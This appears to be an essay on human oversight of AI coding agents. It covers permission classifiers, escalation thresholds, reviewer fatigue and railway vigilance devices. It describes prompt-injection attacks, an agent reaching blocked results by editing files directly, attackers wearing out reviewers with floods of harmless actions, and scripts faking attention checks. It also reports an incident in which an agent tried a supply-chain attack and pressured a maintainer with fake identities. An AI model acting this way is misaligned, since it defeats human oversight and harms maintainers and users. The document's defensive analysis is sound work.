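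Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its August test supports that advice, but the company also benefits from it. Anthropic sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25 percent more code changes. The case against universal approval would hold without Anthropic's data, since low base rates and habituation are both likely to make people stop reading the prompts. The evidence for Anthropic's proposed replacement comes much more from its own tests.

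### Testing the replacement

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that 11 percent of the dangerous commands still got through. He was more concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In the test Anthropic commissioned, an outside company tried 72 such attacks ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. But with permission checks off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the test could hardly show whether auto mode helped. With only 72 distinct attacks, the result is also consistent with a success rate of up to about 4 percent on new attacks.

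Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking helper program that steals data. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which limits the damage even if no one notices the attack.

An independent test had already found a serious weakness in the first version of the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts in which the user's goal is clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk is not. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous ones (95 percent interval, 74 to 87 percent).

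Part of the problem was that the classifier never saw 93 of the 253 actions, because they were edits inside the project folder. When the expected tool was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing files directly. Of the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier blocked about 30 percent of the dangerous ones and 32 percent of the safe ones, so it could not tell dangerous actions from safe ones among these.

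Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their 81 percent and Anthropic's reported 17 percent to the different mix of cases. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about the files and destinations involved, so the benchmark doesn't measure the current version. It does show that a catch rate depends on the cases tested. The 89 percent comes from clearly dangerous commands, so a designer shouldn't apply it to requests whose scope is unclear.

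People can also contribute the most in those cases. A classifier can only guess whether "clean up the old branches" includes branches that colleagues are using, while the user can answer immediately. It is therefore more useful to ask what the user meant than whether a line of code may run. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although it may not always ask at the right moment.

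### When the person has a reason to look

The 1,053 testers reviewed a stream of actions in which nothing marked the dangerous one. A human fallback can instead let the system handle routine cases and send a person only the few that look suspicious, which gives that person a reason to expect trouble. Auto mode comes close to this when it returns to manual approval after three consecutive blocks. On normal internal work, the first classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, so three wrong blocks in a row would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. Often they won't be, because an agent may repeatedly misinterpret a restriction, or the classifier may repeatedly misjudge the task. Anthropic's study did not test how people respond when auto mode hands control back to them, so its 13.6 percent is a poor estimate for that case.

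Anthropic has shown that people review approval prompts badly, but it still recommends that they review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Deliberately examining one important change is a different task from answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon.

In July 2026, people succeeded under those better conditions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given agents internet access and deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure their hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public had become suspicious and examined the code in an isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports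 that this person was a student and had warned the maintainer.

The maintainer was judging a stranger's contribution, with time to think and a specific warning from someone who had inspected it. AISI's staff also responded well once alerted. The agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, but nobody stepped in until the morning of 28 July, after a security alert for unusual data leaving a test system. The team began its review within minutes and shut down every run within an hour.

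These responses don't provide a catch rate, since they come from a single incident that became public partly because people noticed it. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer could also lose their advantage if agents sent the same project fifty plausible contributions a day, nearly all of them harmless. The maintainer would then be in much the same position as Anthropic's testers.

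## Choosing which cases go to a person

A maintainer who receives fifty contributions a day needs help picking out the few that deserve close inspection. An AI system can help by giving each contribution a risk score, handling those below a threshold itself, and sending the rest to the maintainer. As with alarms, a higher threshold means fewer interruptions but more missed dangers.

### Weighing misses against interruptions

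The earlier test of whether a check is worth making also gives the threshold. The system should escalate a case when

p > c / (r × L)

where p is the chance of danger, r the chance that the reviewer stops it, L the loss it would otherwise cause, and c the cost of asking. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a study of approval gates for coding agents, puts the cost of needlessly escalating a safe action at 1 and the cost of letting through an action that should have been blocked at 50. With a perfect reviewer, the system should then escalate anything with more than a 2 percent chance of being that dangerous. With a reviewer who stops half of the dangers, the threshold rises to 4 percent. With one who stops 17 percent, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, it rises to about 12 percent.

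The cases between 2 and 12 percent are no safer than before, but they aren't worth this reviewer's time, so another safeguard has to cover them.

The formula needs a calibrated score, meaning that about 2 percent of the actions scored at 2 percent are dangerous. Turan's guard, a set of rules backed by a language model, gives uncalibrated scores from 0 to 100, so Turan tried different thresholds on 125 hand-labelled actions and counted the errors. Catching every dangerous action meant escalating nearly every safe one, and the policy with the lowest total loss was to escalate almost everything.

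That result depends heavily on the test set. Turan chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 needed approval or blocking, whereas nearly all of a coding agent's ordinary actions are harmless. The calculation also assumes the reviewer never makes mistakes.

### Learning to defer

A risk threshold doesn't account for whether the person would do better than the machine on a particular case. Classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure date back to C. K. Chow's work in 1957. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which developers train a system on the person's answers as well as the correct ones, so it learns where it and the person each tend to make mistakes.

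Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the best possible rule when all errors are equally bad. The system should defer when

P(person is right, given the case) ≥ P(machine's best answer is right, given the case)

A classifier that is 70 percent confident in its reading of an X-ray should hand the X-ray to a radiologist who reads 80 percent of similar ones correctly, but not to one who reads only 60 percent correctly. A rule based only on the classifier's confidence would treat both situations the same way. This matters for agents because people approved nearly all of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier missed, so a system that passes on its hardest cases may be sending people the ones they are worst at.

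Most of these methods assume the person's accuracy stays the same. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases early in the morning and 72 percent late in the morning. A rule tuned to the early figure would send too many cases to the radiologist by noon.

### A reviewer who tires

Turan replaces the fixed reviewer with one whose reliability depends on how much the system has already asked:

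r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

Here l is the number of reviews so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. If C is 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review. Reliability is 0.5 at the fiftieth review and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the sixty-fifth. A dangerous action can now get through because the system never escalated it or because the system had already worn out the reviewer with earlier escalations.

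Turan ran the 125 actions through this model at different thresholds and for three capacities.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to measurements of real reviewers, and says the result follows from the model and is not a finding about people. The data set is also small, and the simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue.

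The 64 percent figure is a poor guide for other settings because it depends on the test set, where 66 percent of the actions were dangerous. By the formula, with a reviewer capacity of 25, even a perfect guard that escalated only the 83 dangerous actions would let 37 percent of them through, because 83 reviews are more than this reviewer can handle. Turan's guard let 42 percent through, which is close to the best result possible under the model. In ordinary use, where dangerous actions are rare, the overload would come from false alarms instead, and the best share to escalate could be a tiny fraction of all actions.

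Escalating less doesn't help by itself, either. If the system escalated a random 64 percent of the actions, the formula implies that about 59 percent of the dangerous ones would get through, compared with about 52 percent if it escalated everything in random order. (The reported figure for escalating everything is higher, at 57 percent, probably because more of the dangerous actions come late in the data set.) Even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops one dangerous action in five, while an action that nobody reviews always goes through. An organisation that cuts escalations to spare its staff therefore lets more dangerous actions through, unless it has a score good enough to leave out mostly safe ones.

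An attacker could also tire the reviewer on purpose by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, if the guard escalates 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions are enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. If the guard escalates only 26 percent, the attack doesn't start to work until the attacker uses about 100 harmless actions. This comparison assumes that the malicious action still scores above the higher threshold used to reach the 26 percent rate.

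The number of cases that can be sent for review depends on the reviewer's capacity, so ten agents that share one reviewer also share one limit. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists ways such systems can fail, including oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene.

### Tracking fatigue or capping the load

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a more elaborate version called FALCON. Their simulated person improves briefly while warming up, then tires along an S-shaped curve. Only cases sent to the person add to their load, which resets each session. The system was trained by trial and error to choose who handles each case based on the case itself and the person's load so far, with upper and lower limits on how many cases it may send. It can therefore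 learn to handle a moderately hard case itself and keep the person fresh for a harder one later.

FALCON beat four earlier methods on image classification, but its lead depended on how quickly the simulated people tired. Zhang and colleagues averaged accuracy on one set of images over every possible split of the work between person and machine. FALCON scored 79.6 percent against 78.8 for the best earlier method when people barely tired, and 72.4 percent against 67.4 when they tired quickly. An organisation whose reviewers barely tire would gain little from FALCON.

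Mou and colleagues' system learns from each person's record, including whether recent answers were right, rather than following a preset fatigue curve. They tested it mostly on simulated people but also replayed 200 real answers from each of three image labellers. For the labellers, accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a method that ignored time, although the smallest gain could be due to chance. In the simulations, withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing when in a session each person usually gets worse. A simple log of accuracy by time of shift might provide much of that benefit.

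*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a method for assigning cases to reviewers. The organisation fixes how many cases each reviewer can take in a batch, such as a day's work, and an optimiser assigns the whole batch at once to keep the expected cost of errors low. The method models each reviewer's accuracy as varying from case to case but not falling with workload. Alves and colleagues tested it on bank account applications with nine simulated fraud analysts. In the main scenarios, accepting a fraudulent application cost about 17.5 times as much as rejecting an honest one. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average across six scenarios, though in one of them it did no better than assigning cases at random.

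A fixed limit is easier to run than a fatigue model because it needs no fatigue curve, and managers can change it each morning as staff come and go. But a limit set at the point where reliability begins to fall wastes a lot of useful reviewing. In Turan's model with a capacity of 25, a perfect guard that stopped requesting reviews after 25 would catch 30 percent of the dangerous actions, compared with 63 percent if it continued. A strict limit makes sense when the remaining cases can wait for a fresh reviewer. If they can't, it is better to track the load, provided the fatigue curve is roughly right.

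Neither FALCON nor Turan's model includes boredom, complacency or loss of skill. The simulated person's performance declines only with work, so someone consulted once a year still performs at full ability. Software optimised with such a model is therefore not penalised for asking too rarely. FALCON's lower limit on the person's workload could prevent this, but Zhang and colleagues use it only to control how the work is divided.

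Deferring rarely also makes it harder to tell how well a reviewer is performing. Mou and colleagues point out that a system learns about the reviewer only from the cases it defers, so one that has stopped deferring can't detect that the reviewer has recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally just to gather feedback, and Alves and colleagues suggest giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases. But if dangers are rare, random cases will provide very little evidence of how often a reviewer misses one.

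### A guarantee for a system that asks less and less

Learning theorists have studied how rarely a system can ask for help and still be safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider an agent that faces T situations in turn. Each time, it can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Some mistakes are irreparable, so the agent can't learn by trying everything.

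Let μ<sub>t</sub> be the chance that the agent's action at step t avoids catastrophe, and m<sub>t</sub> the chance that the mentor's action would. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the separate chances, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

regret = (m<sub>1</sub> × m<sub>2</sub> × … × m<sub>T</sub>) − (μ<sub>1</sub> × μ<sub>2</sub> × … × μ<sub>T</sub>)

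Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. They prove this by dividing the possible situations into many small regions, where an answer in one region doesn't help the agent in any other. An agent that seldom asks has to guess in most regions, and the small risks from its wrong guesses add up to a near certainty of a catastrophe.

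Under stronger assumptions, they prove that both the regret and the rate of asking can fall towards zero as T grows. Their algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method, which it updates by asking at random moments. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor gave the answer it is about to use. The guarantee requires that:

- the mentor follows a fixed policy and answers every question;
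- an answer borrowed from a similar situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's own, with a difference in risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations;
- the agent can measure that distance;
- the agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn. (Formally, it has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of answers the set can produce.)

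The agent is only about as safe as its mentor, so a careless mentor makes the guarantee worthless. The rate of asking can also fall very slowly. The bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T raised to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound allows questions on about 10 percent of a million steps with one feature, and on about 72 percent with ten.

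Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended the result to settings where each action affects what the agent faces next (*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, 2025). They acknowledge that the method in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations and isn't ready for practical use.

The most important assumption here is that the mentor does not change. If the mentor becomes less reliable as questions grow rare, the theorem compares the agent with the mentor as they were before the decline. The agent asks less often over time, but the total number of questions keeps growing, and every answer carries some risk. If the agent asks 1,000 questions and each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.1 percent. If lack of practice raises the risk per answer to one in a thousand, that chance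 is about 63 percent. To keep it low over a longer run, the mentor would have to make fewer mistakes per question, but a person who is out of practice will tend to make more.

A wrong answer can also affect similar situations, because once the agent has stored it, the agent treats those situations as familiar and can repeat the mistake without asking. Its random questions may expose the error, but only if one happens to concern an affected situation before the harm is done.

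For a mentor who is rarely asked questions, losing skill is probably a bigger threat than losing vigilance. The low-prevalence effect depends on the share of dangers among the cases a person sees, not on how often the cases arrive, so someone who gets one question a month still has good reason to look closely if half the questions are serious. But the mentor has to supply the right action, which is harder than refusing a bad one, and the questions that remain are about unfamiliar situations. A person who hasn't done the work for months may be fully alert and still answer wrongly.

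*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar. This helps only where doing nothing is acceptable. If every situation is far from anything it knows, the agent has no safe way to learn.

### Deciding what to ask about

An organisation can often reduce escalations more by limiting the harm a wrong action can do than by improving the guard's risk score. Turan sets the loss from letting an action through at 50 if it should have been blocked and 5 if it only needed approval. If a reliable backup reduces the loss from a bad deletion from 50 to 5, and each escalation counts as a loss of 1, the escalation threshold with a perfect reviewer rises from 2 percent to 20 percent. The reviewer then sees fewer deletions even though the guard is no better at recognising bad ones. This works only if somebody notices the damage while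 the backup still exists, and a backup cannot undo an email that has disclosed a password.

When the possible loss is enormous, following the formula means escalating every action of that type, which could use up the reviewer's whole capacity. It's safer to prevent the agent from taking such actions, or to make them rare enough that someone can examine each one properly.

A reviewer who sees an agent's whole plan may notice dangers that don't show in any single action. In Turan's example, an agent reads a secret, writes a public file and then pushes it to a shared repository. Each step can look harmless even though the sequence leaks the secret. Grouping actions into plans also reduces the number of reviews needed. A person who can handle 25 reviews could cover 250 actions if each plan had ten steps.

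Having a person approve a ten-step plan instead of each command saves less than it seems to, since a plan takes longer to read than a command and one careless approval lets through all ten steps. The system also has to hold the agent to the approved plan and escalate any departure, or the approval will cover actions that nobody has seen. Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts, which is mildly encouraging. But Turan leaves sequences of actions for future work, and the simulation doesn't show how much grouping them would help.

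Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict follower of compliance rules. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The cautious reviewer considered 80 actions unsafe to run without approval, and the pragmatic one only 38. If real colleagues differed that much, the same agent would face about twice as many refusals on one shift as on the next. Because a model played all three reviewers, the result shows only that the labels are open to dispute. Turan alone wrote the labels used to score the guard, so some of the guard's "misses" may be actions that another sensible person would have allowed.

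When the disagreement is about preference, the system can learn what a particular user wants. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share in various situations. Their model predicted people's decisions with 85.1 percent accuracy, or 94.4 percent when they counted only its confident predictions. When the model had none of a person's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 percent. Adding decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8 percent. A few questions at the start could therefore replace many later ones, as long as the person answers them carefully.

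However, an action isn't necessarily safe just because a user is likely to approve it. For questions of safety, an organisation can have several reviewers label the same actions before launch and see where they disagree. If they disagree about whether an agent may install an unfamiliar software package, a written rule can settle the question so that the answer doesn't depend on who is on duty.

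## Checking that the operator is present and attentive

Any rule for sending cases to a person assumes that someone is there and awake to receive them. Railways check this with machinery, because one driver may be in charge of a train more than a kilometre long through a night when very little happens. Railway accident inquiries also provide the fullest account of how such checks fail.

### Three devices

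A dead-man control stops the train unless the driver keeps holding or pressing something. On Canadian National (CN) locomotives in the 1980s, the driver had to hold a pedal against the floor whenever the locomotive's brakes were off. If the pedal rose, a whistle sounded, and six seconds later the brakes came on and the engine dropped to idle. The designers expected a driver who collapsed to release the pedal.

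A vigilance device requires a periodic response. The German Sifa (short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, or safety driving circuit) adds this requirement to a dead-man control. In its common form, the driver holds down a pedal or button and must release it briefly every 30 seconds. If the driver doesn't, a light comes on, then a warning sounds, and shortly afterwards the train stops. The train therefore also stops if a weight is left on the pedal.

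An activity-based alerter counts ordinary driving actions as responses. Moving the throttle or brake or sounding the horn restarts a timer, so the driver has to press a button only after a period without any of these actions. On one type of Australian ore locomotive, a light starts flashing after 70 seconds of inactivity, a tone starts at 75 seconds, and the emergency brakes come on at 90.

| Device | Detects | Misses |
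|---|---|---|
| Dead-man pedal | A driver who leaves the controls or falls away from them | A weight on the pedal, a body slumped on it, sleep with a foot in place |
| Sifa | The same, and a pedal that stays down | A drowsy driver who releases the pedal by habit |
| Activity-based alerter | A driver who does nothing for a whole cycle | A drowsy driver who presses the button or moves the controls by habit |

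A dead-man control reacts within seconds, while a timed device reacts only when its cycle ends. Mok's *System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* puts the delay in Britain at up to 65 seconds, so a train travelling at 125 mph could cover about 3.6 kilometres before it starts to brake.

### Hinton: holding the pedal down on purpose

On 8 February 1986, near Hinton in Alberta, a CN freight train passed a signal to slow down and another to stop. It ran onto a stretch of single track at about 59 mph and hit a passenger train. Nobody on either train had applied the brakes, and 23 people died.

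Many train crew told Foisy, the judge who led the public inquiry, that engineers habitually held the pedal down with something other than a foot (*Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision*, 1986). Some did it because keeping a foot in one position for hours was uncomfortable. But they often left the pedal blocked for a whole trip, which suggested to Foisy that they wanted more than a short rest. They unblocked it when a supervisor rode with them.

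Engineers could also disconnect the pedal by turning a valve, which the railways kept sealed. In 1985, government inspectors examined the pedals on 5,341 locomotives and found 750 (14 percent) not working. They found the seal missing or broken in 524 cases. These figures probably understate the problem, since an inspector would not see a weight that the engineer had removed.

Foisy could not establish whether either train's engineer had disabled the pedal that morning. Colleagues of the freight engineer said they didn't know his habits. Foisy thought it possible that he had disabled it, partly because the train had been out of control for so long, but an engineer who fell asleep with his foot on the pedal would have left the same evidence.

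CN's managers had known about the practice for years. They had reduced the force needed to hold the pedal, tried stricter supervision, and eventually begun installing an alerter that the engineer had to reset at intervals of 20 to 127 seconds, depending on speed. By 1985 they had fitted it to 459 of about 1,800 locomotives. The freight train had one, but on its second locomotive, where it could not monitor the engineer. CN had agreed with the engineers' union to put locomotives with more comfortable cabs in front, and had done so on this train.

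Foisy saw a strong possibility that an alerter in the leading cab would have prevented the collision. That judgement is fair if the engineer was unconscious, but later crashes make it much less certain if he was only drowsy.

### Waterfall: a leg on the pedal

Sydney's Tangara trains had a pedal that should have been harder to defeat, because the driver had to hold it in a middle position. Too much or too little pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. Drivers could instead use a twist-grip handle that worked on the same principle.

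On 31 January 2003, a Tangara train left Waterfall station, accelerated at full power and overturned on a curve at about 117 km/h, killing the driver and six passengers. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* found it highly probable that the driver had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart problem. The deadman pedal, which was meant to stop the train if that happened, worked correctly when investigators tested it afterwards, so they had to find out why it had not stopped the train.

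The investigators recruited three police volunteers of the same height and weight as the driver, who weighed about 118 kg, and had them act unconscious in a simulator. If someone over 110 kg sat with both feet forward on the pedal, the weight of their legs alone held it in the safe position. A volunteer could also hold it there with one foot and crossed legs if the seat was far enough back, or with a knee or foot wedged under the desk or heater. The investigators repeated some of these tests on a moving train and got the same results. A limp hand could also keep the twist-grip engaged, but not reliably.

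Measurements of the pedals help explain this. A driver had to press with 84 to 96 newtons to set a pedal, but it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, about the weight of four to five and a half kilograms. The specification set no minimum for this release force. Drivers tested the device every day and maintenance staff tested it every 90 days. The maintenance test consisted of pressing the pedal until an indicator lit up, and nobody routinely tested whether a collapsing driver would release it.

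The railway was warned in November 1988, the year the trains entered service, when one of its instructors wrote that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal and that he could also jam his feet under the heater. The manufacturer replied in 1990 that it could not reproduce the problem. In 1991 it accepted that the problem was possible in theory, but only with a driver heavier than 115 kg. Over the next 12 years, the railway accumulated letters, risk assessments and studies of adding a vigilance device. The only change the investigators found was to the direction the handle twisted, which the railway made for drivers' health.

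Some drivers were also defeating the pedal deliberately. They wedged the stick of a red signal flag between the desk and the pedal, which left a mark on the underside of the desk. Investigators found such marks in the crashed train's rear cab and in all 29 other cars they sampled. In eight cars, someone had stuck a gum-like substance in the footwell, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance workers may have made some of the marks, but the investigators thought drivers were the more likely cause. The marks don't show how many drivers did this, because a few drivers moving from train to train could have made them all. There was no evidence that the driver who died had ever done it.

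A vigilance device might have saved the train if it had acted quickly enough. The train overturned about 70 seconds after full power was applied. Investigators concluded that the speed-sensitive device on another Sydney fleet would have braked in time. The ore locomotives' 90-second alerter would only just have begun to flash its light. The investigators therefore advised against treating a vigilance device as a complete substitute for a dead-man control, because a train can get into trouble before the device's timer runs out.

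### Pressing the button while half asleep

In the Hinton and Waterfall crashes, something other than an alert driver may have held the pedal down. In more recent crashes, drivers pressed the button themselves, apparently without realizing it.

At about 4:30 a.m. on 2 March 2024, the driver of an ore train near Port Hedland, Western Australia, set off towards a stationary train more than half a kilometre ahead, intending to stop 200 metres short of it. The driver answered four audible alerts, when the gap was 543, 472, 304 and 47 metres, but fourteen seconds after the last one, the train hit the other at 12 km/h. *Low-speed collision between trains M05519A and M05519B* (2024), a report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, reconstructs these events from the locomotive's data.

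The driver, who had more than 30 years' experience, remembered moving the throttle to its first position and then nothing until the impact. The driver was on a fourth night shift in a row and had been sleeping badly, with the light on, after two serious spider bites at the company's accommodation. The driver had a motive to report a blank memory after hitting another train, but the data fit the account. About an hour earlier, the driver had also answered four alerts, then left the power and the brakes on together for some 20 minutes, which the ATSB thought unlikely to be a conscious choice.

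All eight responses came between three and six seconds after the tone began. The driver looked dependable on reaction time alone. Asking the driver would not have helped either, because they reported feeling wide awake before the collision.

A crash at Jumperkine, also in Western Australia, killed a freight driver at 2 a.m. on 24 December 2019. The ATSB's *Collision between freight trains 7MP5 and 2K66* (2024) reports that the driver was short of sleep and had passed 33 green signals in a row over more than two hours. The train then passed a yellow signal and a red one without slowing. For about six minutes before the red signal, the driver used no control except the alerter button, last pressing it about 19 seconds before passing the signal.

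Four months earlier, another driver for the same company had passed a stop signal at Beckwith. The company concluded that this driver had probably kept acknowledging alerts while asleep. It recommended timing the alerts randomly, requiring a more complicated response to them, and using equipment to detect drowsiness, but had introduced none of these measures by the time of the Jumperkine crash.

In a 2004 collision at Macdona, Texas, a freight train passed a stop signal at 45 mph without braking, and chlorine from a ruptured tank car killed three people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Over the Long Haul, Fatigue Kills*. American investigators at the NTSB blamed fatigue. In a passage that the ATSB quotes, they reasoned that working the controls and resetting the alerter are so well practised that they take very little thought, while interpreting a signal takes much more. A person drifting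 into sleep can therefore lose the ability to interpret signals while still able to work the controls and reset the alerter.

On this account, an activity-based alerter can also miss a drowsy driver, who may go on adjusting the throttle by habit and never trigger an alert. Sometimes the activity doesn't come from the driver. In another collision, on the Union Pacific railroad, the NTSB found that an automatic horn sequencer had prevented the alerter from operating, because the alerter registered the sounding of the horn as driver activity.

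These cases show that drivers sometimes reset alerters reflexively, but not how often. Investigators study the trips that end in a collision, and nobody counts the trips on which an alerter woke the driver in time. The Australian rail standard that the ATSB cites notes that drivers say the alerts can wake them.

### The same weakness on ships and in cars

Many ships carry a bridge watch alarm, which the officer on watch must reset every 3 to 12 minutes. If nobody does, it sounds on the bridge and then in the quarters of the captain or another officer. This improves on a train alerter by bringing in a second person, but crews can switch the alarm off. When the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground in Scotland in 2015 under an officer who had been drinking, British marine investigators found that nobody had switched the alarm on.

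Cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision have often checked that the driver is holding the wheel with a sensor that detects small turning forces on it. A weight hung from the rim can produce the same force, and some owners bought weights made to do this. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the safety regulator considered their checks on driver attention inadequate. A software update added more alerts. In April 2024, after further crashes, the regulator opened an investigation into whether the update was enough.

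Drivers can also get used to reminders without trying to cheat. In month-long studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, drivers learned how the reminders worked and answered them quickly, often with a nudge of the wheel, while they kept doing other things. Faster responses might look like better supervision in the car's records, even if the driver has only become better at answering reminders.

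### How much a response proves

All of these devices measure a substitute for attention (pressure, movement or a button press), and a person or object can supply the substitute without the attention. How much this matters depends on how often an inattentive operator would respond anyway. Suppose that attentive operators always respond. Then the chance that someone who has just responded is attentive is

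a / [a + (1 − a) × q]

where a is the share of the time that operators are attentive and q is the chance that an inattentive operator responds. If operators are attentive 90 percent of the time and q is 10 percent, a response raises the chance from 90 to about 99 percent. If q is 90 percent, it raises the chance only to 91 percent. With a flag stick under the desk, q is practically 1, and a released brake says nothing about the driver.

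The same drowsy state can last through many alerts, so repeated responses don't solve this problem. The fourth response adds much less evidence than the first. If q were 50 percent and each response were independent, an inattentive operator would answer four alerts in a row only 6 percent of the time, but the Port Hedland driver answered two sets of four.

Measuring q requires testing people in the condition the device is supposed to detect, such as volunteers kept awake overnight in a simulator, or the police officers who went limp at the controls in Sydney. The manufacturer's test does not measure q, because the technician who presses the button to reset the timer is alert.

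Someone supervising AI agents from a dashboard could face the same kinds of check as a train driver. A button that confirms the supervisor is still watching is a vigilance device, and a timer that resets when the mouse moves is an activity-based alerter. A simple script can satisfy either. Coding-agent users who approve whole classes of command in advance are, in effect, bypassing the check, as a driver does by wedging down a dead man's pedal.

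### Why operators defeat the devices

Physical discomfort is the most consistent reason for wedging the pedal in the rail evidence. Foisy accepted that it was sometimes the motive, and Tangara drivers had complained of injuries resembling repetitive strain. Tangara drivers may also have wedged the pedal because a small shift of the foot could trigger an emergency stop. For long-distance freight, one Australian operator decided against pedals that drivers would have to hold for up to 12 hours, according to a driver's confidential complaint in the ATSB's *Concern regarding a vigilance timing cycle*.

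Engineers, managers and the regulator all knew about the blocked pedals at CN, so discomfort doesn't explain why the practice lasted so long. By the end of June 1986, nearly five months after the collision, the regulator had sent a form to CN's maintenance staff but had still not raised its 1985 inspection results with the railways' operating managers. An engineer who blocked the pedal was more comfortable on every trip, and on nearly all of them nothing went wrong. Repeated warnings lose their force in a similar way, but here the organisation had stopped responding too.

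Foisy recommended that railways dismiss anyone who disabled a safety device and that the authorities prosecute them. Punishment might deter some people, but engineers already removed the evidence whenever a supervisor came aboard, and harsher penalties would give them more reason to hide it. Foisy also addressed the device itself, recommending that the pedal no longer count as meeting the legal requirement.

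Drivers who reset an alerter in their sleep do so unintentionally, so neither comfort nor discipline will stop them. Their employers have to change the response the device requires or reduce the number of exhausted drivers.

### Making attention harder to fake

Random timing is the most common improvement. East Germany's railway introduced it after serious accidents in which drivers had kept working the pedal while asleep. Its new version of the Sifa showed a light at random times and distances, and the driver had to press a button to acknowledge it. After Port Hedland, the mining company BHP also proposed random intervals for its ore trains.

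Random timing stops a driver from pressing the button in a steady rhythm before any alert appears. A driver could do this indefinitely on the Jumperkine locomotive, as tests on a similar locomotive later showed, but the driver in that crash didn't often do it. The Port Hedland driver answered the tone after it sounded. Someone who answers a tone by reflex can do so even when its timing is unpredictable, so random timing might have made little difference in either crash.

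Checking a driver's attention can also distract the driver. In the confidential complaint, the driver objected to a new random cycle that could produce an alert as often as every 25 seconds on long trips, when drivers seldom touch the controls. That rate would mean 144 alerts an hour, while the control-room guideline allows six alarms an hour. Drivers had to look away from the track to check which of several flashing lights was the alerter, and the complainant feared that they would miss signals. The operator answered that random timing prevents a "muscle memory" response and that the new cycle met the national standard. Both could be right, because a device can reduce one kind of inattention while causing another. Neither side offered measurements of missed signals before and after the change.

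BHP's other proposal was to limit repeated use of the same button, so that drivers would have to vary their responses. This addresses reflexive resetting more directly, because the driver has to notice which response the device requires. With enough practice, though, drivers may combine the different responses into one longer habit.

A more demanding check is to ask the operator something that only a person following the work would know. CN had such a rule at the time of Hinton. The conductor, riding at the back, had to radio the front of the train to confirm what the approaching signal showed, and had to apply the emergency brake if nobody answered. A driver can't answer correctly by reflex unless the usual answer is nearly always right. The rule failed at Hinton because the conductor neither got an answer nor braked. CN had earlier added the words "when practicable", which Foisy thought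 had weakened it. A supervisor of AI agents might similarly be asked which agent is currently changing a live system, but this would work only if the supervisor couldn't get the answer from another AI model.

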